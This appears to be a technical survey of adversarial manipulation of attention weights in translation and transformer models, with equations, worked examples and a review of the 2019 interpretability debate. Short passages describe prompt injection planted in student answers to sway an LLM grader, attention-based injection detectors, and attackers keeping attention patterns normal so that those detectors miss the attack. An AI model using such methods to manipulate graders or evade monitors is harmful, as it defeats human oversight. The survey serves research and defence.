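# Adversarial manipulation of attention in recurrent sequence-to-sequence models and self-attention models

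## What are attention weights, and in what ways can they be manipulated?

Attention is a way for a neural network to combine many vectors into one. The network scores each vector, converts the scores into attention weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average. It computes new attention weights for every input, so a word that gets a large weight in one sentence may get almost none in the next. These weights are different from the network's parameters, which are set during training and which deep-learning texts also call weights. Attention was first used in machine translation in 2014, and today's large language models consist mostly of attention layers alternating with simpler ones.

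People also use attention weights to interpret models. Shown as a heatmap over a sentence or a medical scan, the weights look like a record of what the network relied on, and researchers, doctors and auditors have treated them that way. An adversary can therefore tamper with the model's computation or with what the weights appear to show about it. Papers that cite work on one as if it concerned the other cause a good deal of confusion in this literature.

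### Attention in a recurrent encoder-decoder

Early neural translation systems joined two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. A recurrent network reads a sequence one position at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a vector that summarises what it has read. The encoder compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and the decoder wrote the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck, so they kept all the encoder's states and had the decoder compute a new average of them for each word it wrote. On English-to-French translation, with both models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, theirs scored 26.75 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) against 17.82 for the single-vector design.

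Their encoder runs over the source words $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in both directions and joins the two states at each position:

$$\overrightarrow{h}_j = \overrightarrow{f}(x_j, \overrightarrow{h}_{j-1}), \qquad \overleftarrow{h}_j = \overleftarrow{f}(x_j, \overleftarrow{h}_{j+1}), \qquad h_j = [\overrightarrow{h}_j ; \overleftarrow{h}_j]$$

To write target word $i$, the decoder starts from its previous state $s_{i-1}$ and computes an attention score for every source position, then the attention weights, then the context vector:

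$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The context vector and the previous word $y_{i-1}$ then update the decoder's state, and the new state gives the probabilities for the next word:

$$s_i = f(s_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, c_i), \qquad p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x) = g(y_{i-1}, s_i, c_i)$$

Here $v$, $W$ and $U$ are parameters trained with the rest of the network. The score is called additive because it adds a transformed decoder state to a transformed encoder state. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) tests scores that take less computation, including the dot product $s_i^\top h_j$ and a "general" form $s_i^\top W h_j$. It also changes the order of the steps, so that the decoder updates its state first and then scores the source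 positions with the new state.

In these equations, the context vector enters $s_i$, and $s_i$ enters the scores for the next output word, so an adversary who changes a weight at one output word can also alter the words after it. Each state $h_j$ contains information about the whole input sentence, with a strong focus on the words around word $j$. A large weight on position $j$ therefore shows that the decoder drew on $h_j$, but the information it used may have come from other words.

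People began reading the weights as an explanation with the same 2014 work. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted $\alpha_{ij}$ as a grid of source words against target words and found mostly sensible alignments. In "European Economic Area", for example, the model put the weight for the French "zone" on "Area", skipping "European" and "Economic".

### One softmax by hand

The softmax function turns scores into weights. If three source words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

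Softmax attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Raising one score lowers every other weight because the weights must sum to one. Text that receives a large share of the weight therefore leaves less for the rest of the input, although no finite score produces a weight of exactly zero.

### Self-attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence altogether. In their architecture, the transformer, the positions of a sequence attend to each other. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of one position, dotted with the key of another, gives the score between them, and the weights average the values:

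$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. The original model used 64-dimensional keys, so unscaled scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. At such extremes the softmax has almost no gradient and training stalls.

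Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight heads per attention module, joined their outputs, and passed the result through another learned matrix. Its encoder stacked six layers, each with self-attention followed by a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Residual connections add the input of the self-attention and of the feed-forward network to their respective outputs, so a position's own vector moves up the stack whatever the attention weights are.

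The decoder also has six layers, each with two kinds of attention. In self-attention, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero, so no word depends on words not yet written. In cross-attention, which developed directly from the 2014 mechanism, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. The model has 18 attention modules with eight heads each, so it produces 144 grids of weights for one translated sentence, compared with a single grid in Bahdanau and colleagues' model. Anyone referring to a transformer's "attention weights" therefore has to specify which module and head they mean.

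The two categories overlap because "sequence-to-sequence" names a task, reading one sequence and writing another, while "self-attention" names a mechanism. The original transformer belongs to both, since it was a translation system built on self-attention. BERT, a well-known text encoder, uses self-attention but writes no output sequence. For manipulation, the important difference is between recurrence and stacked self-attention. As Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, a signal between two words crosses every position in between in a recurrent layer but takes one step in a self-attention layer. The effects of tampering in a recurrent decoder travel forward through the hidden state. In a transformer, they travel up through the layers and reach later output words only through what the decoder has already computed and written.

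### Measuring a change

Experiments on manipulated attention need to measure how far the weights moved and how far the output moved. Three formulas do nearly all of this work, for distributions $p$ and $q$:

- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln (p_i / q_i)$, depends on the order of $p$ and $q$ and is infinite if $q$ is zero somewhere that $p$ is not.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), $\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel m)$ with $m = (p+q)/2$, is symmetric and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, when $p$ and $q$ have no position in common.
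- Total variation distance (TVD), $\tfrac12 \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$, runs from 0 to 1.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) used Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to compare attention weights and total variation distance (TVD) to compare outputs. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply to that paper, used the same two measures.

### What the adversary controls

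Security researchers classify attacks by what the attacker can control. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists six such capabilities for predictive systems, including control of the training data, the model and the data the model receives in use. The experiments on attention fall into three cases.

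An experimenter can overwrite a trained model's attention weights by replacing $\alpha$ between the softmax and the average, leaving the parameters unchanged. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) did this to a recurrent German-to-English system in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*. When the system translated "verfügbar" as "accessible", most of the weight was on "verfügbar". They removed all the weight from that word and gave the largest share to "alle" ("everyone"), and the model still produced "accessible".

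Wiegreffe and Pinter object to experiments that overwrite attention weights. They argue that the component producing the weights is trained jointly with the rest of the model, so detaching the weights breaks the link that made them a possible explanation. The objection also seems right when applied to threats, since a person who can replace a running model's attention weights could replace its answer just as easily. Overwriting is best seen as a test of what the weights mean rather than as a likely attack.

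Manipulating training is a more realistic worry, since a company that builds a model also trains it. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) penalized models during training for attending to chosen words, such as "he" and "she" in a model that guesses a person's occupation. The resulting models put little weight on those words but still used them. The model itself computes the misleading weights, so nobody has to overwrite them afterwards.

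In the third case, the attacker controls the input, as any user of a deployed system does to some degree. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, placed a crafted patch in an image so that one key moved close to the whole cluster of queries. Under dot-product scoring, that key drew attention from all the queries, and the object detector missed the other objects in the image. The counterpart in language models is prompt injection, where text inside a document is disguised as an instruction. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) describes students' answers with such text planted in them. When the language model Qwen3-4B graded these answers, the planted text drew more attention than the rubric.

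### Two opposite meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" has two senses, which differ in what the adversary wants rather than what the adversary controls. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) defines both for changes to an input. In the older sense, a slight change to the input $x$ changes the prediction, $f(x) \neq f(x')$. In the newer sense, it changes the explanation, $g(f,x) \neq g(f,x')$, while the prediction stays about the same, $f(x) \approx f(x')$.

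The same split runs through work on attention. An adversarial attention distribution, which Jain and Wallace searched for, is a set of weights $\alpha'$ as far as possible from the model's own, with the output $\hat y$ held nearly still:

$$\max_{\alpha'} \ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y', \hat y) \le \epsilon$$

An attention perturbation, as Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, define it for use in adversarial training, is a small vector $r$ added to the scores $e$ to make the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ as large as possible:

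$$\max_{r} \ \mathcal{L}(e + r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert r \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

The symbol $\epsilon$ limits the damage to the output in the first problem, but the size of the tampering in the second.

One model can be vulnerable to both on the same input. For example, a sentiment classifier might read three words with the scores 2, 1 and 0 from before. It multiplies their attention weights by 1, 1 and −9, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function. The review counts as positive if the probability is above 0.5.

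| Change | Attention weights | JSD from the original | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Swap the first two weights | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Raise the third score from 0 to 0.5 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.003 | 0.40 |

Measured by JSD, the swap moves the weights about thirty times as far as the nudge, but it leaves the output unchanged because the first two words have the same effect on the total per unit of weight. The nudge is barely visible on a heatmap, yet it reverses the prediction. The swap illustrates a general point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, that the output does not uniquely identify the attention weights.

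Kitada and Iyatomi show how easily the two senses can be confused. To motivate their defence, they cite Jain and Wallace as having found that attention weights are vulnerable to perturbation. But in Jain and Wallace's opening example, a negative film review, randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. If anything, the model's output depends too little on its attention weights, which makes it robust in the security sense. There were exceptions. When a hospital record did indicate diabetes, shuffling often changed the prediction a lot. Training against small perturbations may be worthwhile for other reasons, but Jain and Wallace's 2019 result is poor evidence of the fragility that such training is supposed to fix.

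### Who relies on the weights

The greatest risk to auditors comes from attention weights that can change without changing the model's output. In medical imaging, *An advanced hybrid deep learning framework for high-precision brain tumor detection* recommends its attention map as a way for doctors to verify that the model is using the right regions of a scan, and so to trust its decisions. However, *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* warns that a high attention score does not necessarily indicate causal importance.

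A heatmap can mislead even when no one has manipulated it. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether heatmaps from medical vision-language models overlapped the marked area better than shifted boxes did, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the model's answer. Every vision-language model in the audit failed at least one test, though classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

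Engineers who defend deployed models worry more about inputs that change the output, and some now use attention to detect or resist them. *Attention Tracker* (2024) detects prompt injection from a drop in the attention that certain heads give to the original instruction. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested that detector in a realistic agent setting and proposed replacing its single threshold with a trained classifier. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) rescales the outputs of a selected fifth of the heads to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

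A detector of this kind gives attackers a reason to change the output while keeping the attention pattern normal, a combination that neither sense of "adversarial" covers. Baniecki and Biecek call a version of this "full disguise" and list it among attacks that plant a hidden trigger in a model.

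## What counts as adversarial attention when a model makes a single prediction?

Adversarial attention is easiest to define for a classifier that reads a text, computes one set of attention weights and gives one answer. Changing the weights can affect only that answer, because no later output depends on it. Jain and Wallace (2019) worked in this setting and defined an adversarial attention distribution as a set of weights that is far from the model's own but barely changes the output.

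### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old hidden state survives each step. The BiLSTM produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each of the $m$ tokens in a text, one attention layer averages these states into a context vector, and a final layer turns the context vector into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question, leaving out a constant term, everything after the encoder comes down to

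$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad z = \theta^\top c = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \alpha_t\,(\theta^\top h_t), \qquad \hat y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logit $z$ is a weighted average of one number per token, $\theta^\top h_t$, which is the token's contribution per unit of attention.

Jain and Wallace trained such models to classify film reviews, news stories, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, and trained related models to answer questions and to determine whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

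The ranking of words in each text by attention weight agreed only weakly with the ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word. Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged about 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts.

"Attention is not Explanation" first tested whether moving the attention weights changed the model's output. It ran the model on each text once, randomly shuffled the weights 100 times, recomputed the output after each shuffle, and took the median total variation distance (TVD) from the original output. The hidden states stayed fixed, so the test measures the effect of moving weight between finished hidden states, not the effect of removing a word from the input. For many texts, shuffling changed the output little, even when one token had held a large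 share of the weight.

The second test replaced chance with a search. For each text, Jain and Wallace looked for $k$ sets of weights at once, as far as possible from the original $\hat\alpha$ and from each other:

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}} \ \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y^{(i)}, \hat y) \le \epsilon$$

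They set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for text classification and to 0.05 for question answering, where small changes spread over many possible answers add up to a larger TVD. In practice, they optimised a version with a penalty for exceeding $\epsilon$, then reported the largest JSD among the sets that stayed within the limit.

For many texts, that JSD came close to the maximum of 0.69. In one negative film review, the model's own heatmap highlighted "waste" and the adversarial one highlighted "was", but the predicted score was 0.01 in both cases. A strong peak in the original weights offered only slight protection.

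As with shuffling, the diabetes task was an exception. The search found very different attention weights for discharge summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, but only weights fairly close to the model's own for summaries that indicated diabetes. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few tokens are near-conclusive evidence of the disease, and that the prediction drops when the model does not attend to them.

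Attention weights also correlated more strongly with gradients when the encoder had no recurrence. In the simplest encoder tested, each hidden state is a transformed embedding of a single word, and no information passes between positions, so a weight on position $t$ is a weight on word $t$ alone. The correlation was about 0.65 on IMDb and 0.81 on the anemia task, compared with 0.37 and 0.42 for the BiLSTM.

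### Why such weights exist

Once the hidden states are fixed, both the logit and the sum of the weights are linear in the weights. For a text with $m$ tokens, an adversary who wants to preserve the prediction must choose $m$ weights that sum to one and keep the logit unchanged. These two linear constraints leave $m-2$ free directions, or 177 for an average IMDb review in this dataset, which has 179 tokens. With $C$ classes, the adversary must preserve $C-1$ differences between logits, which leaves $m-C$ free directions.

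Three tokens are enough to see it. Suppose their contributions are 2, 1 and 0. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give a logit of $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1$, and the weights (0, 1, 0) also give 1. The model assigns the same probability, 0.73, in both cases. Yet the two sets of weights have no position in common, so their JSD is at its maximum of 0.693. One heatmap shows the middle word as the sole basis for the decision and the other shows it as irrelevant. Every set of the form $(t, 1-2t, t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 0.5 does equally well, which is the single free direction that $3-2$ predicts. (A softmax can only approach the exact zeros here.)

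A stricter adversary could preserve the whole context vector instead of one logit, so that nothing downstream could differ. With $d$-dimensional hidden states, the $m$ attention weights must then satisfy $d$ equations plus one for their sum, which leaves at least $m-d-1$ free directions. A free direction is guaranteed only when $m$ exceeds $d+1$, although shorter texts may have one if their hidden states are linearly dependent. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved the corresponding result for a transformer's attention heads. They also showed that the alternatives can be proper distributions, because softmax weights are all positive and a small enough step in a free direction keeps them positive. The weights have less room to change when nearly all the weight is on one position, because the others are then close to zero and cannot fall much further.

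The two counts can differ widely. For a sentence of 19 tokens, the average in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the attention weights can change in 17 directions without changing the logit. No direction is guaranteed to preserve the context vector, because Jain and Wallace's LSTM has 128 units. An average diabetes record has 1,858 tokens, so more than 1,600 directions preserve the context vector even if the joined forward and backward states have 256 dimensions.

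But diabetes is the task on which the search often failed, so counting directions cannot be the whole explanation. The count shows that alternative weights exist, but not how far away they are, which depends on the contributions. Suppose one token contributes 10 per unit of attention and all the others contribute 0. The logit is then $10\alpha_1$, so keeping it fixed also fixes $\alpha_1$. The remaining weight can be redistributed freely among the other tokens, but the JSD can never exceed $(1-\alpha_1)\ln 2$, which is 0.07 if the first token holds 90% of the weight. If a record has no such token, its contributions are all similar, and almost any weights give nearly the same logit. This fits Jain and Wallace's conjecture about near-conclusive tokens.

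Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, tested the idea on artificial reviews with a set number of informative words and the word "something" everywhere else. They trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words, and scored faithfulness from 0 to 1 by how much the predictions worsened relative to how far the attention weights moved. With an encoder that treats each word separately, the score was 0.82 when a review had one informative word and almost zero when three quarters of the words were informative. With an LSTM, it was only 0.03 even for a single informative word, because a retrained LSTM can copy that word's information to other positions, and the model can then attend to those instead.

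The search is easier than one would expect from the equations, for two more reasons. First, when a model is confident, a small tolerance in the score allows a wide range of logits. At a predicted score of 0.01, a change of up to 0.01 permits any score from 0 to 0.02, and therefore any logit below about −3.9. Second, LSTM hidden states tend to resemble each other. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) measured their conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states, at 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, far above the values for randomly oriented vectors. If all the hidden states were identical, every set of weights would produce the same context vector, and the similarity measured in that study partly has this effect.

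### What Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to

Wiegreffe and Pinter responded later in 2019 with three objections. One is that attention weights depend on the component that computes them, which might never produce a given adversarial distribution. Jain and Wallace conceded that their adversarial distributions might be unlikely under the trained attention layer. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) includes this requirement in its definition, counting an alternative set of weights only if the attention head could have computed it, a condition that counting free directions ignores.

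They also argued that a second heatmap that fits the prediction does not make the first one false, because attention offers *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. For example, if a film review contains five complaints, any two may be enough to make it negative. One sufficient explanation may satisfy a developer looking for a plausible reason, but it does not help an auditor who needs to know that a model did *not* use a patient's ethnicity.

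The last objection is that Jain and Wallace optimised the attention weights separately for each text, so they never showed a single model that produces misleading weights across a dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter later trained such models and found that the weights could not move as far as in the per-text attacks. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that different heatmaps can give the same output, because that can be shown one text at a time.

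They supported the argument with baselines missing from the original experiments. For the simplest one, they froze every token's attention weight at $1/m$ and retrained the model. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
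| SST sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On the two news tasks, learned attention adds less than one point, so, unsurprisingly, shuffling the model's attention weights has little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they dropped both news datasets but kept SST as a borderline case. Learned attention helps most on diabetes, the same task on which Jain and Wallace had difficulty with their search, so the two results support each other.

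Their other baseline measured how much attention weights vary without tampering. They trained the same model eight times from different random seeds and computed the JSD between the resulting weights. An adversarial JSD of, say, 0.6 can be interpreted only by comparison with this normal variation. On SST the weights hardly depended on the seed, so the large distances that Jain and Wallace reached there do exceed normal variation. For diabetes records without the diagnosis, the weights already differed widely from seed to seed, so a high adversarial JSD is much less remarkable.

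Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes dataset, the network scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with uniform weights. Arbitrary weights would not have helped the network, so trained attention picks out useful words on average.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing and confirmed that adversarial distributions exist for LSTMs on some tasks. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "explanation" means. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) separates plausible explanations, which make sense to a human expert, from faithful ones, which identify what the model really uses. Adversarial attention distributions are a problem for anyone who presents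 a heatmap as the only faithful explanation, but they don't make the heatmap less plausible.

### Deleting weights instead of moving them

An adversarial distribution may rearrange the weights more drastically than any trained model would. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) made a smaller change. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision flipped. They tested five- and ten-class models for product reviews, film reviews and questions. They too left the hidden states unchanged, because they zeroed the weights at the attention layer.

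A little algebra shows what the test can detect. Deleting item $i$ changes the context vector from $c$ to $c'$, where

$$c' - c = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(c - h_i)$$

A large weight makes the first factor large, but if $h_i$ resembles the average of the other states, the second factor is small and the deletion has almost no effect.

In models that attended over sentences, usually ten or fewer per document, deleting the top-weighted sentence flipped the decision in only about 9 to 14% of test documents. Redundancy probably explains much of this, as Serrano and Smith suggest, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. The top weight still usually mattered more than a randomly chosen one.

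They then deleted items in order of importance until the decision changed, reasoning that a good ranking should need few deletions. For every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. With recurrent encoders, the decision often changed only after most of the items had been deleted. It changed earlier with encoders that mix only neighbouring words, and earlier still in models with no encoder, where attention did about as well as gradients or better. Like Jain and Wallace's results with an averaging encoder, this suggests that the mixing of information across hidden states is a large part of the problem.

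Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) reported a more favourable result in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They estimated how much information the hidden states at each attention rank held about the output, and found that a BiLSTM with additive attention tends to give higher weights to more informative states. This is compatible with Serrano and Smith's finding, because a state can be informative but redundant. However, the estimates pool many texts, so they describe a tendency and don't establish whether a single heatmap is reliable. When two weights were close, their order was unreliable.

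### Sparse attention

Jain and Wallace hoped that sparse attention might do better. If most weights are exactly zero, the few inputs with nonzero weights look like a short list of reasons for the prediction. One way to produce sparse weights is to replace softmax with sparsemax, which returns the probability distribution nearest to the raw scores. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, while softmax gives three positive weights.

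Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) found in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that sparse attention, which puts weight on only a few positions, can closely track which hidden states matter and still be a poor guide to which input words matter. On IMDb reviews, switching a BiLSTM from softmax to sparsemax raised the correlation between attention and the gradient-based importance of the hidden states from 0.77 to 0.98, but the correlation with the importance of the input words fell from 0.36 to 0.31.

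The encoder is again the reason. Meister and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each hidden state was spread over the input, on a scale where 0 means a single word and 1 means all words equally. For the IMDb BiLSTM, the figure was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. A zero weight on position $t$ therefore does not remove word $t$ from the decision, because other states still carry information about it. The correlation did not decline in every case. On SST, the BiLSTM's correlation with input words rose from 0.25 to 0.45, though this is still far below the 0.97 for hidden states.

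Recent work on sparsity aims instead to make a model's circuits easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes a pretrained transformer and trains it further to remove most of its attention connections while keeping its original loss. Far fewer heads and connections then take part in a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also reports that this kind of training makes attention patterns readable with little loss of performance. Both papers concern connections inside the network, where Meister and colleagues also found sparse weights informative. The 2025 paper warns against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of behaviour.

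### The debate since 2025

Researchers still use the arguments of 2019. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws that apply to a court case, cites both sides and adopts the position that attention is "an explanation, not the explanation". It tests its heatmaps by removing the sentences with the highest attention. This is a sensible precaution, but newer work on large language models shows that such a check depends heavily on how it is done.

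In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens that attention ranked highest, removed the rest by either deleting them or replacing them with words from other texts, and measured how much of the prediction survived. They compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. Without that comparison, an explanation can look good simply because any damage to the input hurts the model. For Llama-3.2 on a sentence-inference task, attention beat 86.4% of the random selections under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement, which is worse than chance. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. Across seven models and four tasks, the choice between deletion and replacement changed the verdict on attention in 5 of 28 cases. These results make it hard to defend a claim that attention is or is not faithful without specifying the model, the task and the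 test.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, also changed attention directly, but in models that generate text. They added a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head, which raised the average weight on those tokens by 16 to 24%. Retrieval of earlier context did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B, and the larger Llama showed early signs of harm. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter through what their hidden states contain rather than the attention they receive, but the evidence for this is limited. They ran the Llama models with only two random seeds, and they confirmed the shift in attention at a distance of five tokens but reported the null results at 40 to 90.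 The shift was also small, from an average weight of 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller Llama, whereas Jain and Wallace's search could move nearly all the weight in a text.

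## How do links between decoding steps change the definition?

Unlike a classifier, a translation model chooses each word partly based on the words it has already written. Jain and Wallace required the output to stay almost unchanged when attention is manipulated, but they left sequence-to-sequence tasks to future work. In translation, "the output" could mean one word or the whole sentence, and manipulating attention in a way that preserves the current word may still ruin the rest of the sentence.

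### How a change spreads

The recurrent decoder that Moradi and colleagues tested in 2019 updates its state before it scores the source words, as in Luong and colleagues' design, and each new state takes in the previous context vector:

$$s_t = f(y_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, c_{t-1})$$

The state $s_t$ and the context vector $c_t$ then give the probabilities $p_t$ for the current word.

Replacing $\alpha_t$ changes the context vector $c_t$, which changes the probabilities for the current word. Because $c_t$ also feeds into $s_{t+1}$, the next state shifts even if the current word stays the same. If the word does change, the new word feeds into $s_{t+1}$ as well. The model then computes its next attention scores from the shifted state, so its weights at step $t+1$ differ from those of an untouched run, and the difference carries into later steps the same way.

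While the words stay the same, derivatives give the approximate size of this carry-over. For dot-product scores,

$$\delta s_{t+2} \approx \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\, \Sigma_{t+1} \right) \delta s_{t+1}, \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \sum_j \alpha_{t+1,j}\,(h_j - c_{t+1})(h_j - c_{t+1})^\top$$

The term $\partial f / \partial s$ describes the decoder's ordinary memory. The other term comes from attention. A shifted state changes the attention weights, which changes the context vector, which shifts the state again. $\Sigma_{t+1}$ is the covariance of the source states under the current weights. It is close to zero when nearly all the weight is on one word, so sharply focused attention passes on little of a small disturbance, while attention spread over dissimilar states passes on much more.

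Some decoders do not feed the context vector into their state. Dou, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Forcing for Sequence-to-sequence Model Training*, describe one whose state depends only on the previous state and the previous word. If tampering with attention at one step leaves the current word unchanged, and the decoder always picks the most likely word, then every later state, weight and word is also unchanged. Testing one word at a time is therefore sufficient for that design. The same test can miss much of the tampering's effect in Moradi and colleagues' decoder, or in Bahdanau and colleagues' original one, because both feed the context vector into the state.

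The word a decoder writes at one step can change much of the rest of its output. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a debugging tool, lets users force a translation model to write a particular word and then watch it finish the sentence. One German sentence says that the longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets. The model wrote "when it gets to the streets", having given "to" only a slightly higher probability than "dark". When forced to write "dark", it produced the correct translation. In a summarization model, switching one word from "for" to "on" made the decoder add a phrase about world leaders, and different word choices gave summaries of five to thirteen words. These are demonstrations on single sentences, but when two words are almost equally probable, a small shift in the context vector could have the same effect as forcing a word.

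### A worked example

Suppose three source words have one-dimensional states 1, 2 and 3. At step $t$ the model's attention weights are (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), so the context is 2.0. An adversary changes the weights to (0, 0.6, 0.4), which raises the context to 2.4.

The rest of this toy decoder needs three rules:

- The score of source word $j$ is $s_t h_j$, plus a constant $\ln 2$ for the middle word, so a state of 0 gives exactly the original weights.
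- The next state is $s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + (c_t - 2)$.
- The decoder writes its original word as long as $s_t + c_t$ is below 2.5.

In an unmodified run, the state stays at 0, the context stays at 2, and the sum is always 2.0. With the adversary's weights, the sum at step $t$ is 2.4, so the output word does not change. Anyone who looked only at step $t$ would conclude that two different heatmaps support the same word.

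But the next state is now 0.4 instead of 0. The gap between the scores of source words 3 and 1 grows by $0.4 \times (3-1) = 0.8$, which multiplies the odds of word 3 over word 1 by $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$. The model's own weights at step $t+1$ become (0.16, 0.48, 0.36), the context becomes 2.20 and the sum becomes 2.60, so the output changes even though nobody manipulated the weights at that step.

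The table shows the sum $s_t + c_t$ when the adversary uses the weights (0, 0.6, 0.4) in different ways. If the sum is above 2.5, the word changes.

| Step | Each step changed alone, state restored | Only step $t$ changed, effects carried on | Every step changed, effects carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| $t+1$ | 2.40 | 2.60 | 2.80 |
| $t+2$ | 2.40 | 2.59 | 3.00 |
| $t+3$ | 2.40 | 2.59 | 3.10 |

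When only step $t$ changes, the disturbance hardly fades, because the shifted state keeps pulling attention towards source word 3, which renews the shift. If the weights after step $t$ had stayed at their original values, the shift in the state would have halved at each step (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) and no word would have changed. A decoder that retains less of its previous state, or has wider margins between words, would recover. The decoder here also doesn't take the previous word as input. In a real decoder, the wrong word at step $t+1$ would add a further disturbance.

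### What "output unchanged" can mean

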